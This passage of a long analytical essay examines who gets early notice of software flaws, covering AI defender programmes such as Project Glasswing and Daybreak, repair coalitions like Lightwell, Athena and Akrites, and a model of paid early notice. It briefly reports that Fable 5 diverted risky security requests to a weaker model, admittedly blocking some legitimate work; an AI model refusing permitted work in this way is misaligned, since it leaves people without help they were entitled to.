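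A small host can get advance notice only if someone thinks of it and knows how to reach it. PHP's maintainers needed help to reach even the largest cloud companies. OpenAI and Wiz could help, probably because they already deal with those companies as customers, suppliers or partners. Advance notice can therefore follow commercial ties even if nobody meant to favour those companies. Leaving out a small host is closer to oversight than to favouritism if the host would have got notice once someone named it. A group contact, such as the Slack channel that smaller hosts set up after Meltdown, would help.

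The volunteer packager meets the criteria surprisingly well. Many servers get PHP from him, so his protective role is larger than that of most companies. He has to rebuild the packages for every version he offers, and if he does this in his spare time, he needs more notice than Red Hat, which can assign a team. One person who tells nobody is also a smaller leak risk than a company where dozens of employees know. Read literally, the plan would give him the patch as early as any distributor. If he heard later than Chainguard, OpenAI's criteria would not easily explain why.

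Early notice would also be a burden for the packager, who would have to keep a secret for weeks, give up evenings to test a changing patch, and then cope with a release date that moves forward by a day. PHP's own developers could set aside their other work because the foundation pays them. Someone would have to offer the packager money or another person's help. OpenAI says it wants to give maintainers the capacity to respond, and it could extend that help to the people who package their work.

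The plan leaves other matters to each project. It doesn't set the length of the head start. OpenAI has asked maintainers and operators how long it should be and how to weigh wider notice against the risk of leaks. Zorz's account mentions neither a duty to publish the list of recipients afterwards nor a way for an excluded organisation to appeal, as Xen allows.

OpenAI's position makes such rules more important. In the PHP case it was a finder, the sponsor of another finder and the go-between for large hosts and governments, whereas a coordinator such as CERT/CC has no products to sell to the recipients. The rule that maintainers decide guards against a company favouring its customers, but it protects only organisations the maintainers know about, and PHP's maintainers depended on OpenAI and Wiz to tell them which cloud hosts to contact.

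## Project Glasswing and other restricted AI access for defenders

In the PHP2Shell case, vendors received advance notice of flaws that researchers had found with AI. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let selected organisations use their strongest security models, either before the public or with fewer restrictions. These AI defender programmes give a different kind of head start, which can last much longer than an embargo.

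### A head start on a model

Private notice covers a single flaw in one piece of code, and the head start usually ends on an agreed date. An organisation with early access to a powerful model can search for unknown flaws in its own code and in code it shares with others. It can keep searching for as long as outsiders have nothing comparable, and nobody can set a publication date for flaws that have not yet been found.

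The organisation also becomes a finder: when its model finds a flaw in shared code, it decides whom to tell. Google had that choice before Heartbleed became public, whereas Cloudflare could only act on what somebody had told it.

The advantage can be large. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to a 22 May update in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). That was more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6.

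Organisations that write their own code and have engineers to fix it gain the most. A hospital can use a model to test its own network, but if the model finds a flaw in a supplier's program, the hospital still has to wait for the supplier to fix it.

Leaks are also more dangerous, because someone who steals access to the model can search any code they can get hold of for flaws, whereas a leaked notice lets attackers exploit only the flaw it describes.

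### Project Glasswing from April to October

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, when many partners had already been using its Mythos Preview model for several weeks. Anthropic's launch text, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names 11 partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got the model to use on their own code and on open-source code. Anthropic did not plan to release the model to the public.

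Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Only organisations with access could spend them, but open-source maintainers could apply for access through a separate scheme. Anthropic also donated $2.5 million to two open-source security groups, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

By 22 May Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. On 2 June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in industries such as power, water and health care. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) says a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimates that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

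The count of flaws then rose quickly. Partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). That figure comes from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher.

It is hard to say when the partners' head start ended, because Anthropic opened access in stages.

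| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | Days after launch |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 partners got Mythos Preview | 0 |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations became eligible | 56 |
| 9 June | The public got Fable 5, which blocks high-risk security work | 63 |
| 21 August | Enterprise customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code | 136 |
| 6 October | Vetted organisations and individuals could apply to use Mythos | 182 |

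Fable 5 belongs to the same class of models as Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that Fable 5 passed risky security requests to a weaker model at its launch, and that Anthropic admitted this would also divert some legitimate requests. Cyber Security News reported that Anthropic suddenly suspended access on 12 June, after the US government issued an export control order covering Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic later restored access.

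The public got a model of similar general ability after nine weeks but could not use it for most of the work the partners were doing. In October, Anthropic's public models still had safeguards that "block most cyber work", according to the company's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). In June, Anthropic had expected many competitors to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse.

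Defenders without access to Mythos could still use public models in the meantime. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a scanning tool for its enterprise customers, those customers used it with the public model Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. But Mozilla's results suggest that Mythos found many flaws that such models missed.

### What partners must do about flaws in shared code

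Anthropic allows partners to report flaws to other organisations that need to know, but does not seem to have published a rule requiring this. The partners' contracts are private, so some may require it.

Anthropic at first had users of Mythos Preview sign confidentiality agreements that prevented them from sharing findings, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Loosening the Secrecy Around Claude Mythos*. However, an Anthropic spokesperson said in The Star's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026) that there had never been a special agreement for Glasswing, but that partners had asked for confidentiality and Anthropic had written it into their contracts.

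In mid-May Anthropic began telling partners that they could generally share findings, tools and code at their own discretion. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* lists open-source maintainers, regulators and other companies' security teams among the permitted recipients. It is unclear whether the earlier terms had stopped anyone from reporting a flaw to the code's maintainers. Since Anthropic had invited partners to scan open-source software, it presumably expected them to report at least some of what they found.

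Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets stricter rules for flaws that Anthropic discovers itself. Anthropic aims to tell maintainers as soon as possible, and if they don't reply within 15 days, it tries to bring in an outside coordinator. Maintainers now have 90 days before Anthropic publishes. For reports from January 2027 onwards, they will have 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for others. The policy does not bind partners that find flaws with the same model.

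### OpenAI's tiers and Anthropic's later programmes

OpenAI runs a similar scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Axios reported that by June 2026 OpenAI was vetting researchers and organisations and giving those it approved a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails. OpenAI introduced its wider security programme, Daybreak, in May and later split it into two tiers, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is*. Daybreak Blue lets approved defenders use OpenAI's ordinary models for common defensive work. Daybreak Red offers specialised models for more sensitive work, such as testing whether an attack succeeds.

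About 2,000 organisations and workspaces already had access to Daybreak when OpenAI extended the programme on 3 September to what it calls frontline defenders. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical help, which the company wants recipients to use within six months. The offer started in the United States and gives priority to water and electricity suppliers, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers.

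Of these schemes, OpenAI's most directly favours defenders with few resources. Most of Glasswing's first partners already had large security teams, while a town's water company may have no one who can act on a list of flaws. OpenAI is therefore working with MS-ISAC, which supports thousands of public bodies such as schools and hospitals, to test training and practical help. OpenAI has not yet published results.

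Anthropic widened access to its Cyber Verification Program in October. The program had previously relaxed the safeguards on weaker models for vetted professionals, and it now includes Mythos. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as responding to attacks and checking suspected flaws. Individuals can apply with any paid plan and proof of identity, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Red Team Access allows up to 75 users and is for organisations that test systems by attacking them with permission. Specialized Access allows up to 25 users and covers tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews applicants for this tier together with the US government.

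OSS Scanner, which Anthropic launched on 8 October, gives open-source maintainers reports instead of access to a model. Anthropic's strongest models scan a project's code, and the maintainers receive the findings for free, without waiting for a human to check them. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that testers assessed 97 serious findings from an early version. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was wrong.

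| Programme | Who gets in | What they get | Lead over the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | About 200 organisations chosen by Anthropic | Mythos models | Since April, still open-ended |
| Cyber Verification Program | Vetted organisations and individuals | Mythos and other models with fewer blocks | Since October for Mythos, still open-ended |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved defenders | OpenAI's ordinary models for defensive work | No lead on the model itself, only on permitted uses |
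| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Specialised security models | No announced end |
| OSS Scanner | Established, critical open-source projects | Reports on their own code | Until the maintainers or Anthropic publish |

The head start that OSS Scanner gives maintainers is the easiest to defend, since they have to know about a flaw before anyone else can get a fix. Findings that nobody has checked have no fixed deadline, but a 90-day period may begin if Anthropic later confirms one through its ordinary process.

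### One flaw in a shared library

Suppose a large cloud company in Glasswing uses Mythos to check a library that unpacks compressed files. On day 0, the model finds a flaw that lets an attacker take over the server by uploading a file. A small hosting company outside the programme gets the same library from its Linux distributor. Both companies accept uploads from customers, so they face the same attack. The cloud company fixes its own copy by day 3.

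If it also reports the flaw upstream on day 0, the library's maintainers have a fix by day 14. According to Anthropic's May update, serious flaws found by Mythos Preview take two weeks to patch on average. The distributor needs another two weeks to adapt and test the fix, as in the first section's example, and releases it on day 28. The host installs it the next day.

If the cloud company fixes only its own copy, the host remains vulnerable until someone else finds the flaw and reports it. In the second column of dates, an independent researcher does so on day 150.

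| Event | Partner reports at once | Partner fixes only its own copy |
|---|---|---|
| Partner protected | Day 3 | Day 3 |
| Library's maintainers informed | Day 0 | Day 150 |
| Upstream fix ready | Day 14 | Day 164 |
| Distributor releases the fix | Day 28 | Day 178 |
| Small host protected | Day 29 | Day 179 |

The cloud company is ahead by 26 days in the first case and 176 in the second. The 26 days are fairly easy to justify, because the host would not get its fix any sooner if the partner left its own servers vulnerable. The extra 150 days in the second case result entirely from the partner's silence. If an attacker finds the flaw on day 100 in that case, the host's customers are open to attack for 79 days, while the partner's customers are safe.

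Someone else could well find the same flaw. Anthropic's list of flaws and the examples from OpenAI's Daybreak both include CVE-2026-4890 and CVE-2026-4892, two flaws in the networking program dnsmasq.

The host can't protect itself by watching the partner. If the partner runs the repaired copy only on its own servers, outsiders cannot see that anything has changed. If the partner also includes the copy in a product it sells, attackers can work out the flaw from the update before the library's maintainers hear of it, and the host would then be worse off than if nobody had found the flaw.

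Deliberate concealment is probably less likely than delay. A partner that keeps a fix private has to add it again whenever the library's maintainers release a new version, so it has a practical reason to send the fix upstream. But most of the first partners each found hundreds of serious flaws in their software within a month. Engineers with that many flaws to fix will start with their own products, and may put off writing careful reports for other people's projects.

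Even a prompt report does not guarantee the dates in the first column. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down because they need more time to design patches. If the library has one volunteer and forty reports waiting, the fix might not be ready until day 60. The partner could shorten the wait by sending a tested patch with its report. Somebody also has to tell the distributor that the fix is urgent, which nobody did with Copy Fail.

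### The charge of favouring the well connected

Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers" because they help decide which defenders may use the best tools. It reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Selective access also lets the companies earn money from models they consider too dangerous to release freely. Jim Zemlin raised a similar worry on the day Glasswing launched, although the Linux Foundation, which he heads, is a partner. He wrote in *Introducing Project Glasswing* (2026) that the best security tools must not be concentrated among "the few with the cash and the headcount".

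The test from the first section is whether Anthropic would have admitted a comparable organisation with the same protective role, need and reliability. Anthropic's stated measure is the number of people an attack could harm, which is a principle unrelated to payment. But it works much like Xen's old threshold of 300,000 guests, because a small host fails it even if its customers face the same attack as a large host's customers.

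Outsiders cannot check how Anthropic chose between similar applicants. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name the 150 organisations it added in June. Some of the first partners had commercial ties to Anthropic: Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer its models through their cloud services. All three would have qualified anyway because their software is so important. A better test of favouritism would be how a medium-sized vendor without such ties fared, but there is no public record of this.

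The new tiers are fairer in some ways. Their conditions are public, and a small security-testing firm without well-known credentials can qualify for Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, has two certified testers and can show recent work. This gives newcomers a way to build a record. Applicants that Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days, but there seems to be no independent appeal.

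Existing Glasswing members move into Specialized Access. New applicants have to show that they are authorised to test critical systems and explain what work they cannot do with Red Team Access. Running a power grid does not by itself qualify an applicant. It is unclear from the announcements whether Glasswing members must meet the same conditions. If they do not, they keep an advantage because Anthropic chose them first.

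Anthropic's main reply to the charge of favouritism is that its partners' fixes protect everyone who relies on their software. This is convincing for Firefox, because anyone who updates the browser gets Mozilla's fixes. It is less convincing for Cloudflare, which found 2,000 bugs in the systems that run its service. Fixing them protects Cloudflare and its customers but not a competing network. When a bug is in a shared library, the benefit to others depends on whether the partner reports it upstream.

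The other reply is that wider access would help attackers. Cyber Security News reported that Mythos Preview produced working exploits on the first attempt 72% of the time, compared with 0% for an earlier Opus model. In May, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. This is a strong argument against releasing the model to everyone in April, because most of the flaws it could find had no fix.

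The risk of misuse is a weaker argument against giving outsiders a model's results than against giving them direct access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explained in August that most of the risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can steer the model. A customer who receives only a patch or a list of flaws in its own code cannot ask for an exploit. Anthropic therefore let enterprise customers scan their code with Mythos 5, more than four months after the first partners got direct access.

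Anthropic could perhaps have offered such scans to small vendors earlier, although it says it spent the time developing safeguards. A malicious customer might still get a public library scanned by copying it into its own account, so Anthropic has to know who its customers are and monitor what they scan.

OpenAI now also argues for broader access. In late August, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* urged governments to expand trusted access programmes faster. It called for hospitals, water utilities and local governments to get capable defensive AI through trusted security providers. A small host could benefit in the same way if its existing security provider had access to the model.

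### What outsiders have gained so far

The best evidence comes from Anthropic's own scans of open-source code. By 2 November, according to its disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew that maintainers had patched 629 of the flaws, about one in eight. Anthropic sent some reports without a human checking them first, so not every reported flaw is real. Distributors may not have released the upstream patches, and operators may not have installed them.

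Some of the patched software belongs to projects that fared badly in 2018. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. It also found a flaw in FreeBSD that let a stranger run code on a machine. OpenAI's Daybreak found another 34 flaws in FreeBSD and a 23-year-old one in OpenBSD, The Hacker News reported in June. Neither project had to be well connected to receive these reports, because the companies were searching its code for flaws rather than looking for partners.

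Maintainers' opinion of the reports has improved too. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, quoted by Pogorelec, called the AI reports of about 18 months earlier "appalling", but said Anthropic's were as good as people's and sometimes better. He particularly valued reports with a working exploit, because an engineer can verify them straight away.

Much less is known about what Glasswing's partners have done for others. The total of 129,000 flaws does not separate those in partners' own products from those in shared code, and no published figure seems to show how many partners reported upstream or how quickly. Anthropic's dashboard covers only Anthropic's own reports. In October Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that although partners had uncovered many flaws, the project had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

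Anthropic has the longest list of unrepaired flaws in other people's software. By 2 November, its models had found 37,966 possible flaws in open-source code. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, and Anthropic had sent another 3,225 straight to maintainers. Nobody had reviewed or reported more than 28,000 others, so finding them has not made the software's users safer. Many may be minor or mistaken, though 94% of those reviewed were real.

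OSS Scanner speeds up reports, but maintainers must still check them, and Anthropic intends it for projects that can already keep up with reports of serious flaws. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, the company accepts established projects with a critical effect on security and considers how many people and other projects depend on them. A small project run by one overworked volunteer is therefore unlikely to get the faster reports, and would probably struggle to use them without help writing fixes.

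## Shared repair programmes: fixes for members first or for everyone at once

AI models find flaws in open-source software much faster than volunteers can repair them. Between 28 May and 25 June 2026, companies and one non-profit launched four programmes to help with repairs. Patch the Planet and Akrites aim to release each fix to everyone at the same time. Lightwell and Athena give fixes to paying or enrolled members before the public gets them.

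| | Lightwell | Athena | Patch the Planet | Akrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run by | IBM and Red Hat | Chainguard | OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits | Linux Foundation |
| Launched | 28 May | 15 June | 22 June | 25 June |
| Who finds flaws | Its own engineers and AI tools, and customers | Members | OpenAI, Trail of Bits and Calif | Members and outside programmes such as Glasswing |
| Who writes fixes | IBM and Red Hat | Chainguard | Trail of Bits, with maintainers | A shared response team, with maintainers |
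| Who pays | Subscribers | Chainguard and its customers | OpenAI and its partners | Members and Alpha-Omega |
| Who governs | IBM and Red Hat | Chainguard | OpenAI picks projects, maintainers control fixes | A governing board |
| Who gets protection before disclosure | Paying customers | Members, and customers of its security partners | Nobody by right | Possibly critical infrastructure |

The division into members-first and equal programmes comes from *Patching the Commons*, an independent comparison sheet based on the launch documents. The sheet wrongly dates Athena to late June; Docker (2026), a founding member, announced it on 15 June. It also describes Akrites' founders as largely parts of the Linux Foundation, although 18 of the 19 are companies. Its main division is broadly right, but the two "equal" programmes have exceptions.

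### What members get first

IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat committed $5 billion and more than 20,000 engineers to Lightwell, which repairs the versions of open-source packages that companies already run, so a bank can fix a flaw without a major upgrade. According to Red Hat, Lightwell's early users were 11 financial companies, including Visa and JPMorganChase.

At its commercial launch that summer, Lightwell had two paid services. Lightwell Network offers a catalogue of more than 6,500 repaired packages. Clearinghouse Premier lets participants submit flaws and request fixes for particular versions under embargo. Red Hat sold Premier only to financial companies at first and plans to add government, health care and telecommunications later. The company's announcement mentions embargoes only for Premier, so Network customers may get little or nothing before disclosure.

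The Stack's *Red Hat's $5 billion answer to Mythos* reported that Red Hat's Lightwell programme sends fixes to paying members first and upstream afterwards. Red Hat had not decided how long everyone else would wait. It wants the delay to give customers time to install a fix, but attackers may find the flaw in the meantime. Customers with a premium contract would also help choose which packages Lightwell covers. A large bank could therefore influence whether a library gets repaired, while the library's maintainers have no say in how Lightwell is run.

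Athena belongs to Chainguard, whose early release of fixed PHP images later angered PHP's maintainers. Members submit flaws, many found through Glasswing or OpenAI's Daybreak, and Chainguard removes duplicates and builds repaired versions. Each submitter decides what to share, with whom, and how long the embargo lasts, according to Help Net Security's *The Chainguard Athena coalition already shipped 2,000 patches* (2026).

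Members can use the repaired versions for 30 days before disclosure, according to Chainguard's *Athena*. That is about twice the longest embargo on the linux-distros list. On disclosure day, the repaired versions also go to all customers of Chainguard Libraries, a commercial product.

Some outsiders also get protection early. Athena sends details of flaws to security partners, which tell it in advance what kinds of attack they can block and how much time they need. According to Chainguard's *Expanding Athena*, a filter then matches each flaw to the partners that can act on it. A hospital whose website sits behind Cloudflare, for example, could be protected without doing anything or knowing about the flaw, while one that uses none of the partners has to wait for the fix.

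The 30 days may understate some members' lead. Chainguard had already produced 2,000 patches when it launched Athena, and expected the first disclosures about a month later. Disclosures began on 28 September. If members could install the first patches as soon as they were ready, some had them for more than three months before disclosure.

### Exceptions to equal treatment

In Patch the Planet, engineers from Trail of Bits use OpenAI's models to look for security flaws in projects whose maintainers have agreed to take part. They check every finding by hand before reporting it, and write patches and tests. OpenAI reported that by 22 June they had worked on 19 projects, found hundreds of security issues and got dozens of patches accepted. Maintainers pay nothing, and they decide which patches to use and how to disclose the flaws.

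The programme has no members who could get a fix first. But in the PHP case, close to 100 vendors prepared in secret before the public was told. This was staged notice, since the known recipients had fixes or protections to prepare, and there is no sign that any of them paid for early notice. The sheet's label is therefore right about payment, but it does not mean that everyone is told on the same day.

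Akrites collects reports, removes duplicates, prepares patches with maintainers and publishes each flaw and its fix together. Poireault (2026) reported in *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* that Akrites would begin accepting reports that month.

Operators of critical infrastructure may get help from Akrites before disclosure. In its launch announcement, the Linux Foundation (2026) promised to help them install patches "before vulnerable systems can be targeted". SecurityWeek's *Linux Foundation Unveils New Open Source Security Project Akrites* quoted the foundation as saying it would measure success by "patch deployment, not publication". The promise could mean only quick help on the day of disclosure. But attackers can now turn a published fix into an exploit within hours, so a power company that must test updates for days would need to start before disclosure. If Akrites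 allows that, the company gets a head start, which may be justified.

A second exception comes from Athena, which passes its finished fixes to Akrites for disclosure. Suppose a bank in Athena installs a repaired library 30 days before disclosure. A small hosting company gets the same library from a Linux distributor that needs two weeks to adapt the fix. If the distributor first hears of the flaw on disclosure day, the hosting company gets its fix 44 days after the bank, and the flaw is public for the last 14 of those days. If Akrites tells the distributor two weeks ahead, the hosting company is protected on disclosure day, still 30 days after the bank. Even if Akrites treated everyone equally, the bank would keep the lead it got from Athena.

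Akrites also promises last-resort fixes only for the latest version of a package. Many companies and hospitals run older versions, and they can't use such a fix until they upgrade or someone adapts it. Lightwell sells that adaptation work. Chainguard says that when a flaw affects only older versions, it will give everyone the patch files on disclosure day. Those files are useful to a hosting company with an engineer who can apply them, but much less useful to a hospital with one IT worker.

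### Membership and secrecy in Akrites

Organisations that contribute money or engineers to open-source security can join Akrites. According to *Patching the Commons*, open-source projects can join only as Associates, the lowest tier, which has no part in governance. They do not pay, but the governing board decides which projects to invite. The Rust Foundation, which supports the Rust programming language, is the only founder that is not a company, and the launch announcement does not say whether it has a vote.

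The Linux Foundation promises that fixes will reach each project "on maintainers' terms". That promise gives maintainers control over their own code but no say in Akrites' general rules, such as which operators get help first.

The sheet also reports that outsiders cannot send flaws to Akrites directly and have to go through members, who sign confidentiality agreements. Until disclosure, Akrites marks the details TLP:RED, the strictest level of a standard labelling scheme, so recipients may not pass them on, even to colleagues. The sheet describes the rules at launch, and some may have changed since. For example, it says that Akrites used CERT/CC's platform VINCE, which CISA replaced in September.

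Strict secrecy matters because Akrites' members include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which run large clouds. If one of them lends an engineer to the response team, that engineer could learn of a flaw that also affects the employer's servers. TLP:RED forbids the engineer from warning the employer. If everyone obeys, a large cloud company gains no advantage over a small host by contributing staff. But outsiders would find it hard to detect an engineer privately breaking the rule.

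### When a maintainer is inactive

Akrites will act as "maintainer of last resort" for critical packages that have no active maintainer. In late July a poster on oss-security, a public mailing list, repeated a rumour that Akrites would publish its own version of a package whenever the project did not fix flaws "fast enough". David Wheeler, who works for the Linux Foundation but not on Akrites, replied that this would happen only if nobody was actively maintaining the package.

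Sebastian Pipping, another participant, then asked what "active" meant, and how many weeks without a fix or other change would make a maintainer inactive. Kroah-Hartman suggested that an article by Alpha-Omega might explain the method, but did not give a number.

The answer matters to small projects because a volunteer with forty reports waiting may look inactive when they are only overwhelmed. Stepping in too early would take decisions away from the volunteer, including when to disclose, while waiting too long would leave users without a fix that Akrites could have written. Akrites could reduce the risk of stepping in too early by publishing its definition and letting a returning maintainer take the package back immediately. Chainguard describes the role as looking after a package only until a real maintainer returns.

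### Akrites and the distributors' list

In the same discussion, Albert Veli worried that Akrites would duplicate the distributors' private list and split the community between two processes. Alan Coopersmith of Oracle disagreed, writing that Akrites handles a flaw from the first report onwards, while the distributors' list is involved only at disclosure, when a fix already exists.

Francis Perron, who directs Akrites' response team, confirmed this on 4 August. He said the team wanted to use existing disclosure processes and was already looking into how to work with distributors.

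Akrites would prevent a lot of unfairness if it told distributors about flaws through the list. Red Hat, which is a founder of Akrites, and Debian, which is not, would then get notice under the same published rules, as would volunteer projects such as Slackware. If Akrites relied on its own members instead, Debian could again learn of a flaw at the same time as everyone else, as it did with Copy Fail. FreeBSD and NetBSD could get notice through the wider sister list, but OpenBSD is on neither list and would need a separate arrangement.

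### An economic model of paid early notice

Organisations were selling early notice of software flaws long before AI could find them. In 2001 the publisher of BIND, the most widely used DNS software, proposed a paid forum whose members would learn of BIND's flaws early. The same year, CERT/CC helped found the Internet Security Alliance, whose paying members were to get CERT/CC's warnings before the public. Soon afterwards a company called iDefense began paying finders for flaws and warning its subscribers.

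Kannan and Telang (2005), in *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?*, asked whether users as a whole gain when an intermediary pays people who report software flaws and charges subscribers for private warnings. In their model, a finder and an attacker race to discover a single flaw. If the finder wins, the intermediary warns only its subscribers, who can then protect themselves completely. If the attacker wins, everyone is open to attack, including subscribers.

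Some users would lose much more in an attack than others. A user subscribes if their potential loss, multiplied by the probability K that the subscription prevents an attack, is greater than the fee. For the spread of losses in the model, the intermediary makes the most profit by charging 4/9 of K times the largest possible loss. At that fee, only the third of users with the most to lose subscribe, and the other two-thirds are left out. The subscribers account for about 70% of the potential losses.

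The intermediary can earn even more if it leaks the flaw, by which Kannan and Telang mean making it public without safeguards such as a patch. Suppose the finder has a 50% chance of discovering the flaw over the product's life and the attacker has a 40% chance. The probability that the finder discovers it first is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4/2), or 40%.

If the intermediary then discloses the flaw responsibly, a subscription helps only when the attacker would have found the flaw later, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4/2, or 10%. If the intermediary leaks the flaw, attackers can use it against every non-subscriber, so a subscription prevents an attack in 40% of cases. This makes the subscription worth four times as much, so the intermediary can charge four times as much if nothing else changes.

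Kannan and Telang compared this business with a coordinator like CERT/CC that pays finders nothing and warns everyone for free. They counted subscription fees among users' losses.

| Arrangement | Result for users as a whole |
|---|---|
| Paid intermediary that leaks | Almost always worse than the free coordinator |
| Paid intermediary that does not leak | Better if few finders would report without payment, worse if many would |
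| Publicly funded coordinator that pays finders and warns everyone | Better than both unless so many would report anyway that payment is pointless |

The first result holds across most of the model even when no finder would report a flaw without payment. A free coordinator would then have no flaws to pass on, but users would still be better off than with an intermediary that leaks. The intermediary's subscribers would suffer fewer attacks, but the fee would offset much of that benefit, and leaks would expose everyone else.

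### How well the model fits the 2026 programmes

Lightwell is the closest match, since it charges subscribers and repairs their software first. Athena matches less closely, because its members also supply the flaws. Patch the Planet and Akrites resemble the publicly funded coordinator, but their funding comes from companies instead of taxpayers.

The model has a single intermediary, but in 2026 there are several. JPMorganChase belongs to Lightwell, Athena and Akrites, as well as Glasswing. Competition may keep prices down, although Ashesh Badani, Red Hat's chief product officer, expects only two or three such groups to survive.

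No evidence suggests that Lightwell or Athena leaks flaws, and both promise to send fixes upstream, so the fairer comparison is with the model's non-leaking intermediary. But in that case the model assumes that responsible disclosure does not harm non-subscribers, which was more plausible in 2005. Chainguard's *Summer of Clearinghouses* reports that in its own experiments, a published advisory became a working exploit in less than an hour. A small host that needs a week to install a fix is now in danger from the moment of disclosure, when members are already safe. This makes early access more valuable, much as a leak does in the model, even though the intermediary has behaved properly.

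Finders such as Anthropic also report many flaws without payment from the users they protect. In the model, that favours warning everyone for free.

The model's biggest weakness is that it leaves out repair. In the model, a subscriber needs only a warning to be safe, and nobody has to write a fix. In 2026 flaws are plentiful but engineers to repair them are scarce, and much of what Lightwell's customers pay for is the engineers' work.

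### Whether subscriptions help everyone else

The best argument for members-first access is that subscriptions pay for repairs that later reach everyone. At Akrites' launch, the chief executive of the security company Endor Labs said that fewer than 5% of the thousands of open-source flaws validated in recent months had a patch. If banks pay for a fix that nobody would otherwise have written, a hospital that gets it a month later is still better off than it would be with no fix.

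Chainguard's second reason is that a fix can reveal the flaw, so before disclosure it can go only to organisations that Chainguard can vet and hold to an embargo. This is a good reason to vet recipients but not to charge them, since Xen vets small hosts for its list without selling them anything.

The Stack likens Lightwell to ordinary Linux distributions, whose users can pay for support or wait for upstream patches, but the order in which fixes are released differs. With Copy Fail, the fix was public before Red Hat began adapting it, so AlmaLinux could use the same code and finish first. If a fix goes to members before it goes upstream, a smaller distributor has no code to adapt, however fast its engineers work.

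The funding argument also depends on how many fixes get upstream. In July Chainguard wrote that only about 6% of one major programme's findings got upstream, and that even good coordination might reach only half of the projects. It promised to publish the share of its own fixes that upstream projects accept, and criticised services that boast about the size of their collections instead. Its Athena page lists 21,175 validated flaws but no upstream share. Red Hat says it submits its fixes upstream, but maintainers still have to accept them, and its launch announcement does not include the number accepted.

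By the first section's test, a bank's head start is favouritism if the only difference between the bank and a small host with the same need is a contract. The bank has a better claim to early access if its subscription paid for the fix. Its claim is much weaker if a volunteer reported the flaw for free or a maintainer had already written the patch, because the host then gets nothing in return for waiting.

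Even a paid-for fix should not stay with members indefinitely, because everyone else is exposed until they get it. Athena at least states a period of 30 days. Red Hat could set a similar limit for Lightwell, so outsiders would know the longest they might wait for a finished fix.

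## How rediscovery by AI changes the case for a small circle

Doerr and others defended the small Meltdown circle by arguing that every extra recipient might leak. This argument is strongest when leaks are the main threat. But if outsiders with AI models can find the same flaw within weeks, the secret may not last, however few people the finder tells.

### The leak argument in numbers

Suppose each of n recipients has a probability p of leaking during the embargo, independently of the others. The probability that nobody leaks is (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, a secret shared with 10 recipients is kept about 90% of the time, and one shared with 100 is kept about 37% of the time.

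Now suppose outsiders rediscover the flaw at a rate of r per day. The probability that none of them finds it in T days is e^(−rT), where e is about 2.718. If r is 0.01 (roughly a 1% chance each day) and the embargo lasts 90 days, this is e^(−0.9), or about 41%. The flaw stays secret only if nobody leaks it and no outsider rediscovers it, so the overall chance of secrecy is the product of the two probabilities.

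| | 10 recipients | 100 recipients | Small circle's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks only | 90% | 37% | 54 points |
| Leaks and 90 days of rediscovery | 37% | 15% | 22 points |

The advantages are calculated from unrounded figures. In both rows, the small circle keeps a flaw secret about two and a half times as often as the large one. For every 100 flaws, excluding 90 organisations keeps 54 more secret in the first row but only 22 more in the second, because rediscovery leaves fewer secrets to protect. The excluded organisations lose the same preparation time in both rows.

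These numbers are only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on p. Manion's account of CERT/CC's few leaks suggests that p is well below 1%. If p is 0.1%, the small circle's advantage is about 9 points without rediscovery and 3 or 4 with it.

The model also assumes that leaks and rediscovery are independent, but each can cause the other. Outsiders who hear a rumour learn where to look, as when Chainguard found the PHP flaw overnight from a hint. Rediscovery, in turn, adds another person who can leak the flaw.

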